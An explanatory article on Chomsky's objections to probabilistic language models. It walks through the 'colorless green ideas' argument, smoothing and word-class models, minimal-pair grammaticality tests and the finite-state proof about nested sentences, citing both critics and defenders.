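# Chomsky's objection to probabilistic language models

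## What the objection says

The American linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1950s that statistical models of language predict strings of words without explaining language. He founded generative grammar, which describes a language by explicit rules, and he holds that children are born equipped for such rules. For a long time the argument mattered mainly to linguists, psychologists and philosophers, but it reached a wider public after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that works by predicting words, at the end of 2022. A few months later Chomsky responded with *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), a New York Times essay he wrote with the linguist Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, director of artificial intelligence at a technology company.

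A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, usually by predicting each word from those before it. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, "dog" 0.01 after "the", and "barks" 0.02 after "the dog". Multiplying the three gives the probability of "the dog barks", which is one in 100,000.

The language models of the 1950s were word-chain models (n-gram or Markov models), which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. A word-chain model that uses two preceding words would continue "The keys in the car" based only on "the car". It would rate "is" as more likely than "are", because "the car is" is much more common than "the car are". A neural language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, makes its predictions with a neural network, which contains many numerical weights that training adjusts to improve the predictions. It can use thousands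 of preceding words, and it can learn that the verb in this sentence must agree with "keys". Much of the dispute is about whether an objection to word-chain models also applies to neural ones.

Chomsky, his allies and his critics often treat four separate claims as one. The claims are that a probabilistic model cannot represent the grammar of a language, that no one could learn a grammar from data without innate structure, that a model may predict language well without explaining it, and that the machine itself does not understand language. Each can be true or false independently of the others. For example, someone could accept that a neural network represents English grammar very well and still deny that it explains why children end up with that grammar.

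### Probability and grammar

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky gave linguists the task of writing, for each language, a device that generates all of its grammatical sentences and no ungrammatical ones. A sentence is grammatical here if it is well formed by the rules of the speaker's language, even if it is unlikely, false or nonsensical.

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky gives a small generative grammar with ten rules, none of which involves probabilities. A sentence consists of a noun phrase, an auxiliary verb and a verb phrase. A verb phrase consists of a verb and a noun phrase, and a noun phrase is either a noun alone or a determiner and a noun. The other rules supply the auxiliary and the words ("the", "may", "sincerity", "boy", "frighten"). The rules generate "sincerity may frighten the boy", with "frighten the boy" grouped as a unit, but cannot generate "boy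 the frighten may sincerity".

In 1957, Chomsky argued that no ranking by probability could separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. If word strings are ranked by their statistical resemblance to English, he wrote, grammatical and ungrammatical strings appear throughout the list. His best-known example was the nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". He concluded that "probabilistic models give no particular insight into some of the basic problems" of syntax. He softened this considerably in a footnote, where he allowed that probabilistic models of the use of language "can be quite rewarding". He also did not rule out a closer relation between statistics and syntax, saying only that every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws.

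The claim about representation first applied to the models then available, but Chomsky later put it more harshly. In *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, a criticism of the philosopher W. V. Quine, Chomsky (1969) dismissed the notion of the probability of a sentence as "entirely useless", which on its face rules out every language model. Critics have mostly answered this harsher version. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig agrees that a word-chain model cannot capture all of language, but objects that Chomsky rejects every probabilistic model because of the failings of one old kind.

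In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) set out the objection step by step and argue that its conclusion does not follow. According to the objection, language is a system that generates sentences from structured representations, and Chomsky showed in 1957 that string statistics cannot characterise such a system. The objection concludes that language models do not model language because, like word-chain models, they learn statistics from strings. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system that learns from strings may represent more than strings. People learn language from sound, yet nobody infers that they can represent only patterns of sound.

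The ten rules above become a probabilistic context-free grammar if we assign probabilities wherever they offer a choice, for example 0.7 to the rule "determiner and noun" and 0.3 to "noun alone". Every sentence the grammar generates then has both a structure and a probability. The existence of such grammars refutes the claim that being probabilistic prevents a model from representing grammar. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular neural network has learned anything of the kind.

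### Learning and innate structure

The claim about learning came later. David Lightfoot, in an introduction to *Syntactic Structures*, notes that the book has nothing on grammars as mental systems that childhood experience triggers. By 1965 Chomsky was treating a grammar as a description of something in the speaker's mind, which required him to distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of the language, from performance, what the speaker says and understands on a given occasion. Scientific American's *Chomsky's Theory of Language Learning Dead?*, a defence of Chomsky against two critics of his account of language learning, gives the example of a person who knows how to spell "language" (competence) but types "langauge" in a hurry (performance).

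A child developing linguistic competence hears a finite sample of speech, and many different grammars would fit it. In *Aspects*, Chomsky reasoned that the child must therefore start with a specification of the form a human grammar can take, and a way of choosing among the grammars of that form that fit the sample. He observed that the speech children hear is limited and often defective, yet the grammars they arrive at are strikingly uniform and hardly vary with intelligence, motivation or emotional state. He wrote that this leaves "little hope" that a learner who knows nothing in advance about the general character of language could learn much of its structure. Linguists call the part of the argument that relies on the limited data the poverty of the stimulus.

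Chomsky insisted that the issue was factual and that no one could settle it in advance. He ruled out only the learning procedures that linguists, psychologists and philosophers had developed by then, such as cutting speech into segments and sorting the segments into classes, and these did not include neural language models.

Chomsky calls the innate endowment universal grammar, meaning whatever is specific to language and limits which languages humans can acquire. A defender of Chomsky in Scientific American illustrates it with questions. English speakers accept "What did you hear Tonia say that Ellen took?" and reject "What did you hear a rumor that Ellen took?", though they typically heard neither sort of sentence as children. The proposed explanation is that the language faculty comes with two classes of long-distance link between parts of a sentence, and links of one class cannot reach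 into a clause like the one attached to "rumor". On this account, a child only has to learn which class a construction belongs to in order to know whether the restriction applies.

According to the same defence, Chomsky never offered a theory of language acquisition, only a theory of the starting conditions that make acquisition possible. On this account, a child can still learn from observation and analogy that "take" needs an object, for example. Critics would therefore be misreading Chomsky when they credit him with the view that children do not learn language from data at all.

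### Innate, and innate for language only

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Most people shown the numbers 2, 4, 8 continue with 16, by doubling. The formula n² − n + 2 also fits these numbers, but it gives 14 next. Nothing in the data favours doubling, so the preference must come from the learner.

Any learner that goes beyond its data has such a bias, and in a child some of it has to be innate. Most critics of Chomsky accept this but dispute that the innate part is specific to language. An inborn tendency to connect events that occur close together would help a child with neighbouring words, but it would help just as much in learning that thunder follows lightning, so it wouldn't be specific to language. An inborn ban on questions about something inside a clause that follows "a rumor that" would be useful only for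 language.

Chomsky's 1965 arguments do not support these two claims equally. The fact that children learn from thin and defective data shows, at most, that they bring something to the task. The observation that grammars do not vary with intelligence is better evidence for a special language faculty, since if general reasoning built the grammar, one would expect cleverer children to end up with better ones. But this evidence is weaker than it may look, because a general learning mechanism that all children share, and that has little to do with measured intelligence, would produce the same uniformity.

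Futrell and Mahowald say that language models are not evidence against innate biases, and that some human biases may well be both innate and specific to language. They deny that the biases must be narrowly linguistic, or that they must be hard, in the sense of excluding some grammars altogether. The biases they find in neural networks are soft preferences, which make some generalisations easier to reach than others and come partly from constraints useful for many tasks. The linguists Rawski and Heinz object that every learner has hard limits, since none can entertain a hypothesis it cannot compute, and that biases tied to one network design are already specific to a domain. Futrell and Mahowald answer that on these definitions all learners have hard, domain-specific biases, which makes the terms meaningless. They seem right about the terms. But it is still unknown which kind of bias children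 have, and a neural network's success cannot settle that, because it shows only that one sort of learner can do without a built-in grammar.

Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023), in *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, reject the term "inductive biases" because it suggests gradual induction that built-in assumptions merely speed up. In their view, universal grammar offers a limited set of structural options, and children quickly settle on those of their own language from a few informative sentences.

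### Prediction and explanation

The claim about explanation is the one Chomsky himself has made most consistently. In *Aspects* he called a grammar descriptively adequate if it matches the intuitions of native speakers. A theory of language is explanatorily adequate if, given the data a child receives, it selects that grammar over rivals that fit the same data. On this view, covering many facts is no great achievement, because conflicting theories can often do it equally well. The 2023 essay applies the same standard to machine learning, which, Chomsky and his colleagues write, "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws".

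Chomsky's defenders reject the claim that ChatGPT refutes him. Milway, in *A Response to Piantadosi (2023)*, maintains that Chomsky never denied that a statistical model could produce grammatical English, and that he expected such a model to out-predict any scientific theory, given enough data and computing power. Milway quotes Chomsky in 2022 describing two ways a system can be deficient. A system that is too weak can in principle be fixed, since one can "add another trillion parameters", double the data, "and maybe do better". Chomsky thought a system that is too strong could not be fixed. He said GPT would learn a language that breaks the rules of human language as readily as a real one, so we learn nothing about language from it.

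These texts support Milway on the main point, since Chomsky never says in them that a statistical model could not write fluent prose. But "maybe do better" is weaker than a prediction that the machines would win, and in 2023 he did make claims about what they could not do. The Times essay says that the correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". Bever and colleagues tried ChatGPT on "the chicken is ready to eat", in which the chicken may be either the one eating or the food, and reported that ChatGPT took it to be the food. They wrote that errors of this sort cannot be diagnosed or fixed within the statistical enterprise.

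That last statement is a prediction about performance, and spot checks of this kind become outdated. When Futrell and Mahowald gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a more convoluted puzzle, built on the invented word "glart", it gave the intended answer. They add that they do not generally endorse testing models with single prompts, and that caution also applies to the chicken example.

### Whether the machine understands

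One claim is that the scientist has no explanation, and the other is that the machine has no understanding. The Times essay moves from the first to the second without much notice. In the second, Chomsky and colleagues criticize the program's own thinking. They write that the "deepest flaw" of such programs is the lack of any capacity to say what could and could not be the case, and they describe the programs as stuck in a "prehuman or nonhuman phase of cognitive evolution".

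One of their complaints is that the programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". By Chomsky's own account in *Aspects*, ordinary speakers cannot do so either, because the rules lie far below consciousness and what a speaker reports about them may be wrong. Being unable to state the rules therefore does not distinguish the programs from a fluent child. The remaining charge, that the programs cannot reason about what might have been otherwise, concerns thought in general, and none of the other three claims depends on it. Futrell and Mahowald reply that, with long, coherent conversations now routine, it is hard to maintain that the strongest models do not understand language at all, even if they understand it differently from people.

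### Who makes the case now

Chomsky's latest text on the subject appears to be his commentary with Bever, published on 6 December 2023. He had a stroke that June, and Time reported a year later that he had difficulty speaking and was recovering in Brazil.

Others have taken up the argument, several in commentaries on an article by Futrell and Mahowald, who quote and answer them in their reply of April 2026. Bolhuis and colleagues defend the strong form of the claim about representation. They call language models "useless for linguistics" and say the models' probabilistic nature is the complete opposite of the recursive function of the human mind. Murphy and colleagues grant that the models capture statistical regularities in text but deny that they infer grammar as humans do. Howitt and Lidz point out that the models do not follow the same course of learning as children, and Rawski and Heinz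 dispute the terms critics use to describe the learner's biases.

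## Colorless green ideas sleep furiously

Chomsky's best-known argument against probability compares two arrangements of the same five words. In *Syntactic Structures* he set them side by side:

(1) Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.

(2) Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but any speaker of English can tell that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. A statistical model would therefore rule out both on the same grounds, as "equally 'remote' from English". Since speakers do tell them apart, he concluded that "grammatical" cannot mean "probable".

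He supported the contrast with observations of how people handle the two strings. A speaker reads (1) with normal sentence intonation, but gives every word of (2) its own falling tone, as if reading a list. Speakers also learn (1) faster and remember it better. He made the same point with single words. Someone who has never heard "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile" knows at once that only "whale" makes the sentence grammatical.

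One might reply that (1) could turn up in some far-fetched context, while (2) never would. Chomsky answered that a theory of grammar has to explain this difference. He also rejected the idea, which he attributed to the linguist Charles Hockett, that linguists draw a sharp line between possible and impossible sentences only by rounding very low probabilities down to zero. Rounding cannot separate (1) from (2) if they are equally improbable.

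Chomsky chose nonsense so that meaning could not explain the contrast either. "The child seems sleeping" is easy to understand and still ungrammatical.

The weak point in the argument is the inference that a statistical model must treat the two strings alike because nobody has ever said either one. That inference holds for a model based only on how often each string has occurred.

### A "useless" notion

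Chomsky made his 1969 remark that the probability of a sentence is a useless notion while arguing with Quine, who described a speaker's language as a set of dispositions to say things. Chomsky took these dispositions to be probabilities of utterances. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, quotes Chomsky's reason, which is that on empirical grounds the probability of his producing a given English sentence is "indistinguishable" from that of his producing a given Japanese one.

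Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, takes the main argument to be that the notion of a sentence's probability contradicts itself, because a new sentence must have probability zero, yet people produce new sentences all the time. The words Quine quotes are a little weaker, since two probabilities may be too small to tell apart by observation without being zero. Both versions assume that nobody can estimate the probability of something that has not been observed.

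Quine replied that his account concerned probabilities "in certain definable 'circumstances'", a phrase Chomsky had skipped over. Solubility would be an idle notion too, Quine wrote, if it meant the probability of dissolving regardless of whether the thing is in water. For a language model, these circumstances are the preceding words. After a page of English, a model trained on both English and Japanese will give an English continuation a far higher probability than a Japanese one.

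### Counts, smoothing and word classes

The obvious way to estimate a probability is to count. Suppose a small text uses 80 different words, and "green" occurs 20 times, 12 before "grass" and 8 before "leaves". From these raw counts, the estimated probability of the word after "green" is 0.6 for "grass", 0.4 for "leaves" and zero for the other 78 words, including "ideas". A word-chain model multiplies such estimates, so a single zero gives the whole sentence a probability of zero. With raw counts, Chomsky was right, because two strings made entirely of unseen pairs both get zero.

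Smoothing moves some probability from events that appear in the data to events that don't. The simplest method adds one to every count. The 80 candidates after "green" now share 100 counts, with 13 for "grass", 9 for "leaves" and one for each of the rest. The probability of "grass" drops to 0.13 and that of "leaves" to 0.09, while that of "ideas" rises from zero to 0.01. The unseen words now have 78% of the probability, which is far too much, and better methods give them much less.

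In *Formal grammar and information theory*, Pereira (2000) compares raw counting to drawing a curve through every point in a set of measurements. The curve fits those points perfectly but predicts the next one badly because it also fits the sample's random variation. One of the earliest smoothing methods, by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, was published in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book.

Smoothing removes the zero probabilities, but it does not by itself separate (1) from (2). If no pair in either string has occurred, add-one smoothing gives every pair a probability that depends only on how common its first word is. The two strings would then differ in probability only because "colorless" and "furiously" are not equally frequent, which has nothing to do with grammar. The model also needs some way to treat "green ideas" as similar to pairs it has seen.

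A model with word classes estimates how strongly "green" belongs to each of a few classes and how often "ideas" follows words of each class, rather than directly estimating how often "ideas" follows "green". The probability of a second word y given a first word x, p(y | x), is then the sum, over all classes c, of p(c | x) × p(y | c).

Take two classes, A for words that nouns tend to follow and B for words that verbs tend to follow, with these invented figures:

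| | "green ideas" | "ideas green" |
|---|---|---|
| First word belongs to A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| First word belongs to B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Second word follows A | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Second word follows B | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of second word given first | 0.00181 | 0.00014 |

The model makes "green ideas" about 13 times more probable than "ideas green", though neither pair appears in its training data. Each five-word string has four pairs of adjacent words, and a 13-fold advantage at every pair would multiply to about 28,000.

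Classes also make the model much smaller. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of all pairs has 100 million entries, but 16 classes need only about 320,000 numbers.

Pereira trained a model of this kind, with 16 classes, on newspaper text without labelling any words as nouns or adjectives. The training procedure, expectation–maximisation, starts with a guess about the classes, estimates how likely each class is for each pair of words in the text, uses those estimates to update the model's probabilities, and repeats. Under the trained model, (1) was about 200,000 times more probable than (2). Pereira concluded that even a very simple statistical model can meet "Chomsky's particular challenge".

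Newspapers might have printed Chomsky's sentence after it became famous, so Norvig repeated the calculation on Google's scans of books from 1800 to 1954, before Chomsky published the sentence. He used a much cruder model, with add-one smoothing and no classes, and still found (1) about 10,000 times more probable. The model didn't need classes because, by Norvig's account, every two-word part of both strings had appeared in print by 1955, although neither whole string had. So Chomsky was probably right that the strings were new but wrong that their parts were, at least if pairs count as parts.

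In a footnote to *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky objects that a grammatical sentence can contain a sequence of word classes that nobody has produced before, such as a record number of adjectives in "I saw a ___ house". Pereira's model can handle this example because it looks only at neighbouring words, and one adjective following another is not new. But the footnote also gives the example "the man who ... are here", where a phrase of any length can fill the gap. As with "the keys in the car", a model that looks only at neighbouring words misses the mismatch, here between "man" and "are". The next section covers the proof about nested sentences, which establishes this weakness formally.

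### How hard is the test?

How much more probable the grammatical string is depends heavily on the model. In *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (2018), Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, who are sympathetic to generative grammar, used a model that predicts each word from the two before it. It made the grammatical string only about 38 times as probable as the ungrammatical one. The researchers still conceded that Chomsky's argument fails for these two strings.

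Sprouse and colleagues then ran a harder test, comparing all 120 possible orders of the five words. For each of the 7,140 pairs of orders, they collected four judgments of which string was more acceptable. They converted these judgments into a rating for each string using the Elo system, which ranks chess players. Three strings rated higher than Chomsky's original, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously".

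They also checked how often each model agreed with people on whether an ordering was better or worse than the original. The word-chain model got 35% of these comparisons wrong. A small neural language model, trained on the same 100 million words of British English, got 12% wrong. Ranking the original above its exact reversal is therefore an easy test, which a model can pass while misjudging many other orderings. But the neural model erred about a third as often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all models trained on strings fail in the same way.

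### When the ungrammatical string is more probable

Probability and grammaticality are still different things. GPT-2, a neural language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "the moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "the moon emerge". *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain that a string's probability depends on its meaning as well as on whether it is grammatical. "The moons emerge" is less probable because people on Earth mostly talk about one moon.

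They put this into a simple model of writing. A writer has a message m and usually expresses it correctly, but has a small probability of making a slip. The probability of a string s is then the sum, over all messages and both outcomes g (correct or slip), of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m).

Suppose a writer intends to say that the moon emerges with probability one in a million, and that several moons emerge with probability one in ten billion. Suppose also that the writer makes an error once in a hundred attempts and that ten errors are equally likely, so each particular error occurs once in a thousand attempts. Then "the moon emerges" has a probability of about one in a million, and "the moon emerge" about one in a billion. The ungrammatical sentence is ten times as probable as the grammatical "the moons emerge", which has a probability of about one in ten billion.

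Length has a similar effect. Grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, and their probabilities shrink as they get longer. If a model gives some ungrammatical string a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences will be less probable than that string. No cut-off on raw probability can therefore separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones.

The usual answer is to compare minimal pairs, such as "the moon emerges" and "the moon emerge", which differ in one respect and include only one grammatical sentence. Both sentences are attempts at the same message, so the message's probability cancels out of the ratio between them. In the example, the grammatical sentence is a thousand times more probable, and it would still be if the message were a million times rarer.

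This depends on the pair being well chosen. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is correct and "he went to the store herself" is not, but a model might reasonably give the second a higher probability because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia". The method also assumes that the faulty string is not a likely slip for a much more common message. "The moons emerge" and "the moons emerges" differ by a single letter, but the second could easily be a slip for "the moon emerges", so with the numbers above it would get a higher probability than the correct sentence.

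Hu and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. If messages affect probability as much as they suppose, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, and they were. The difference in probability within a pair should also correlate with the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences, and it did. In English, this second correlation was weaker for pairs whose meanings differed more, as predicted, but the Chinese data did not clearly show this.

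GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B, which Meta released in 2024, each gave the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair the higher probability about 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so 80% is not the limit of what language models can score. The result is also not strong evidence that these two models had learned grammar. When Sprouse and colleagues ran their models on 137 contrasts from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, the word-chain model got 77% right and the small neural one 76%. The scores are not strictly comparable because the collections differ, but a model that sees three words at a time can evidently get most contrasts like these right. Success on the pairs that such a model gets wrong would be better evidence of grammatical knowledge than the average score.

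Probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences much less well when the sentences are not paired. Hu and colleagues pooled all the sentences and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Even after corrections for length and word frequency, the figure never went above 75%. Hu and colleagues present this as support for Chomsky's 1957 prediction about rankings by probability, but they disagree with him about what it implies. Even a model that had learned the rules perfectly would rank some ungrammatical sentences above grammatical ones, because the messages that the sentences express also differ in probability.

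Evelina Leivada and colleagues, whom Hu and colleagues quote, see the need for pairs as a fault in the models, because people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. That is a difference in what one can infer from a model's output, but it is weaker evidence about what the model has learned, because human judgments don't depend only on grammar either. People also rate a sentence lower when it describes something implausible, so linguists routinely use matched pairs to test people.

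Hu and colleagues argue that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical, instead of using probabilities, underestimates its grammatical ability. A model trained on text without the word "grammatical" could handle sentence structure just as well and still be unable to answer the question.

### Likelihood and correctness

The linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir raised a more basic objection in 2024, in a reply to Ambridge and Blything's *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics* (2024). Ambridge and Blything studied why English allows both "the ball rolled" and "someone rolled the ball", but only "the man laughed", not "someone laughed the man". They found that text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model, predicted how acceptable people find such sentences. They argued that linguists' verbal explanations either make no precise predictions or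 need extra assumptions and hand-prepared data to make them.

Fox and Katzir answered that a theory of human language has to distinguish what is correct from what is likely, and that all the best theories do. A speaker can judge that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is good English and also that nobody would ever say it. A language model assigns the sentence a single number, which training adjusts to match how likely a string is. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, called the distinction "entirely foreign" to such models. Katzir (2026) still lists it among the basic considerations about how the mind's language system is built.

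This objection is stronger than the one from 1957 because smoothing doesn't resolve it. It would hold even if a model gave (1) a million times the probability of (2).

The probabilistic context-free grammar described earlier does distinguish the two, because it assigns zero probability to every string its rules do not generate. As Norvig points out, any yes-or-no model is also a probabilistic model whose only probabilities are 0 and 1. Neural language models instead give every string a nonzero probability. Hu and colleagues defend this as sensible for a system that has to handle the mistakes people make.

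For neural models, the reply has to be that a sentence's probability can have two causes. According to Hu and colleagues, grammaticality and message jointly determine the probability, so a researcher can see the effect of grammaticality by holding the message fixed. Fox and Katzir do not entirely disagree, since they allow that probability is sometimes close enough to grammaticality to be informative.

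Researchers still dispute whether the model itself has anything like a standard of correctness. Minimal pairs cannot settle this, because the researcher who writes each pair decides which sentences share a message, so the model doesn't have to. Fox and Katzir are right about what a language model is trained to produce, but their argument cannot settle the question either, because a network might still come to represent correctness separately if doing so helped it predict. Finding out would require examining the network's internal workings as well as its output.

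### Whether grammaticality comes in degrees

Fox and Katzir's distinction is easiest to maintain if every sentence is simply correct or incorrect, but many critics of Chomsky doubt this. Norvig cites phrases that some speakers accept and others reject, and that some people judge differently from one day to the next. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, but "it quaked her bowels" is an attested English sentence. A yes-or-no grammar must either treat this sentence as an error or change its rules to allow it, and the new rules will then also allow many unacceptable sentences. A probabilistic grammar can record that "quake" usually takes no object but occasionally does.

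Norvig also gives an argument from language change, which he takes from the linguist Steve Abney. English vowels shifted over about two centuries. If grammars consisted of on-off switches, one fifteenth-century speaker's switch might have flipped a day before another's, so that a request for ale was heard as a request for an eel. With probabilities, the change can be gradual.

Chomsky did not insist on a sharp line between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In a footnote to *Syntactic Structures*, he suggested that "levels of grammaticalness" might replace it. He said this made no difference to his argument, since (1) and (2) would be on different levels while remaining equally remote from English statistically. He was right that whether grammaticality is graded and whether it is probabilistic are separate questions. Levels are degrees without probabilities, and a probabilistic context-free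 grammar assigns probabilities while still sharply separating the strings it generates from those it does not. Showing that grammaticality is graded would therefore not show that it is probability.

Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin tried to connect the two, in work that Sprouse and colleagues describe and criticise. They took 500 sentences from a collection of British English and used Google Translate to translate each into Chinese, Japanese, Norwegian and Spanish and back. This produced 2,000 sentences with many kinds of faults. People's ratings of these sentences formed a continuous scale, and language model scores, corrected for sentence length and word frequency, correlated with the ratings. Lau and colleagues argued that, since linguists test their theories against such judgments, a theory that predicts the whole scale should be preferred to one that predicts only two categories.

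Sprouse and colleagues reply that a rating measures more than grammar. People reject some sentences that the rules allow because they are hard to process, such as those with one relative clause nested inside another. They also overlook some errors, such as a verb that agrees with the wrong noun. A yes-or-no grammar combined with these effects would also produce a continuous scale of ratings.

They also tested the same two models on sentences from David Adger's syntax textbook and the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. The models' scores accounted for 27–31% of the variation in people's ratings of the textbook sentences and 13–15% for the journal sentences. Linguists' labels, grammatical or not, accounted for 75% and 61%. Reducing the models' scores to two categories as well, with a cut-off chosen to suit the models, accounted for 26–29% and 14–18%.

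The comparison somewhat favors the linguists. Their labels record their own judgments of the same sentences, so their agreement with other people's judgments is partly agreement between two groups of raters. Sprouse and colleagues admit that using the labels as predictors is a bit circular, and that no single grammar yet generates all the labels for the journal sentences. The models had to produce their scores from text alone. The models also date from 2018, so their failures are weak evidence of what neural language models can do now.

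The result does undermine one inference, that continuous ratings imply a continuous grammar, because two categories accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. It doesn't explain the rest, which was a quarter of the variation for the textbook and more for the journal. Sprouse and colleagues agree that linguists would be better off with a full theory of how graded judgments arise, but they point out that hardly any branch of cognitive science has such a theory of its own data.

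## Nested sentences

A model with word classes can tell "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from its reverse, but it still uses only neighbouring words. Chomsky's second argument, which smoothing does not resolve, concerns sentences inside other sentences. It applies to every device with a finite number of internal states, including word-chain models. Chomsky set it out in *On the Limits of Finite-State Description* (1956), a short note for an MIT laboratory report, and gave an informal version in *Syntactic Structures* a year later.

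### The finite-state proof

A finite-state device produces a sentence one word at a time. It starts in an initial state and changes state with each word until it reaches a final state. The words that can come next depend only on the current state. In Chomsky's example, the device produces "the" and then either "man", which leads to a state that allows only "comes", or "men", which leads to a state that allows only "come". Adding a loop that produces "old" after "the" allows "the old man comes", "the old old man comes" and so on, so a device with finitely many states can generate infinitely many sentences.

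A finite-state device cannot generate some very simple languages. One is the language whose sentences are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, always n copies of a followed by n copies of b. Suppose a device with five states generated exactly these strings. Of the six strings with n from 1 to 6, at least two, say aabb and aaaaabbbbb, must put the device in the same state after the last a. From that state it can finish with either two b's or five, so it can also produce two a's followed by five b's, which is not in the language. The same argument with k + 1 strings rules out any device with k states.

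English appears to contain the same pattern. Chomsky pointed to "if ... then", "either ... or" and "the man who said that ... is arriving today". In each, an early word determines a later one, and the sentence between them may itself be one of these kinds. An example with all three is "If either the man who said that it would rain is arriving today or the trains have stopped, then we should wait".

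The device must remember which opening words it has read and in what order, not only how many. Two nested openings, each "if" or "either", can form four sequences: "if if", "if either", "either if" and "either either". These must close in reverse order, with "then then", "or then", "then or" and "or or" respectively. If two different sequences led to the same state, the device could close one with the words that belong to the other. It therefore needs a separate state for each sequence, or at least 2<sup>m</sup> states for m levels of nesting. Ten levels need at least 1,024 states, and twenty need more than a million. If nesting has no limit, no finite number of states is enough.

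Chomsky agreed that a finite-state grammar of English would exist if we set an arbitrary limit on how deeply sentences can nest, say ten levels. But he thought this grammar would be too complex to be of interest, since it would be little better than a list of sentences. In his view, linguists treat languages as infinite because this makes the description simpler.

Pullum (2011), in *On the mathematical foundations of Syntactic Structures*, doubts that Chomsky ever had a sound proof for English. *Syntactic Structures* only sketches one and refers readers to a 1956 paper, whose argument was invalid as first printed. Chomsky changed the definitions for a 1965 reprint. Pullum also reports a 1957 objection by Svenonius that m states are enough where Chomsky claimed 2<sup>m</sup>. Chomsky's original definition considered changing only one pair of linked words at a time, and a language that allowed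 only one such change per sentence would need far fewer states than 2<sup>m</sup>. The figure of 2<sup>m</sup> holds for the nested openings above because each choice is independent of the others.

Pullum's other objections concern English itself. "If" does not require "then", as "If it rains, we'll stay in" shows, and "either" can occur without "or". Even if no finite-state device can generate a particular part of English, one might still generate the whole language. For example, a finite-state device can generate all strings of any number of a's followed by any number of b's, but none can generate only those with equal numbers of each.

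A different construction closes this gap. "Dogs dogs chase chase cats" means that dogs chased by other dogs chase cats. Among strings made up of one or more copies of "dogs", then one or more copies of "chase", then "cats", English allows exactly those with equal numbers of "dogs" and "chase". A finite-state device can check whether a string fits this pattern, and two finite-state devices running in parallel can be combined into one. So if a finite-state device generated English, another would generate exactly the strings of this pattern with equal numbers of "dogs" and "chase", which the proof for a and b shows is impossible.

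The result still depends on counting sentences as grammatical when nobody can judge them by ear. With four copies of "dogs" and four of "chase", the sentence is gibberish to any listener. Chomsky would call it grammatical because the process that forms the shorter sentence also forms this one, and he would attribute the listener's trouble to performance. The theorem is therefore about competence, and someone who rejects the distinction between competence and performance can reject the theorem.

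### Chains, states and probabilities

Norvig uses a simpler example to show what a word-chain model misses. In "I never, ever, ever ... fiddle around in any way with electrical equipment", "ever" can be repeated any number of times. The subject "I" requires "fiddle", while "she" would require "fiddles". If the model predicts each word from the previous five and there are more than five "evers", the five words before the verb are all "ever", so the model can't use the subject to choose the verb form.

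Norvig's essay adds that a finite-state model that is not a Markov chain can make the verb agree with the subject across any number of "evers". After "I", the model enters one state, loops there for each "ever", and leaves with "fiddle". After "she", it enters another state with its own loop and leaves with "fiddles". Two paths are enough because the model only has to keep track of whether the subject was "I" or "she".

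Chomsky (1956) had already shown, in *Three Models for the Description of Language*, that finite-state devices can do more than word chains. His example was a three-state device that produces any number of b's between two a's or between two c's, but never a string that starts with a and ends with c. The only infinite example in *Syntactic Structures*, the one with "old", requires checking only neighbouring words, so Pullum suspects that Chomsky did not grasp how rich the finite-state languages are. The three-state device is evidence against this.

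The proof depends only on which strings a device can produce, not on their probabilities. In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky mentions that one could assign a probability to each transition between states, but sets this aside because he is studying grammatical structure.

Phrase-structure rules, by contrast, handle nesting easily. Chomsky generates the language of a's and b's with two rules: replace Z with ab, or replace Z with aZb. Starting from Z, applying the second rule twice gives aZb and then aaZbb, and the first rule then gives aaabbb. If the first rule has probability 0.7 and the second 0.3, the string aabb has probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it uses each rule once.

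A word-chain model that uses one preceding letter, trained on a large sample of the grammar's output, would learn that *a* is followed by *a* with probability 0.3 and by *b* with probability 0.7. It would also learn that *b* is followed by *b* with probability 0.3 and by the end of the string with probability 0.7.

| String | Phrase-structure grammar | Word chain |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.7 | 0.49 |
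| aabb | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| aaabbb | 0.063 | 0.004 |
| aab (not in the language) | 0 | 0.147 |

The word chain makes the faulty aab more than three times as probable as aabb. Both models are probabilistic, so probability cannot be the cause of the error. The chain fails because it does not track how many a's still need a b. If it used more preceding letters, it would still fail on longer strings.

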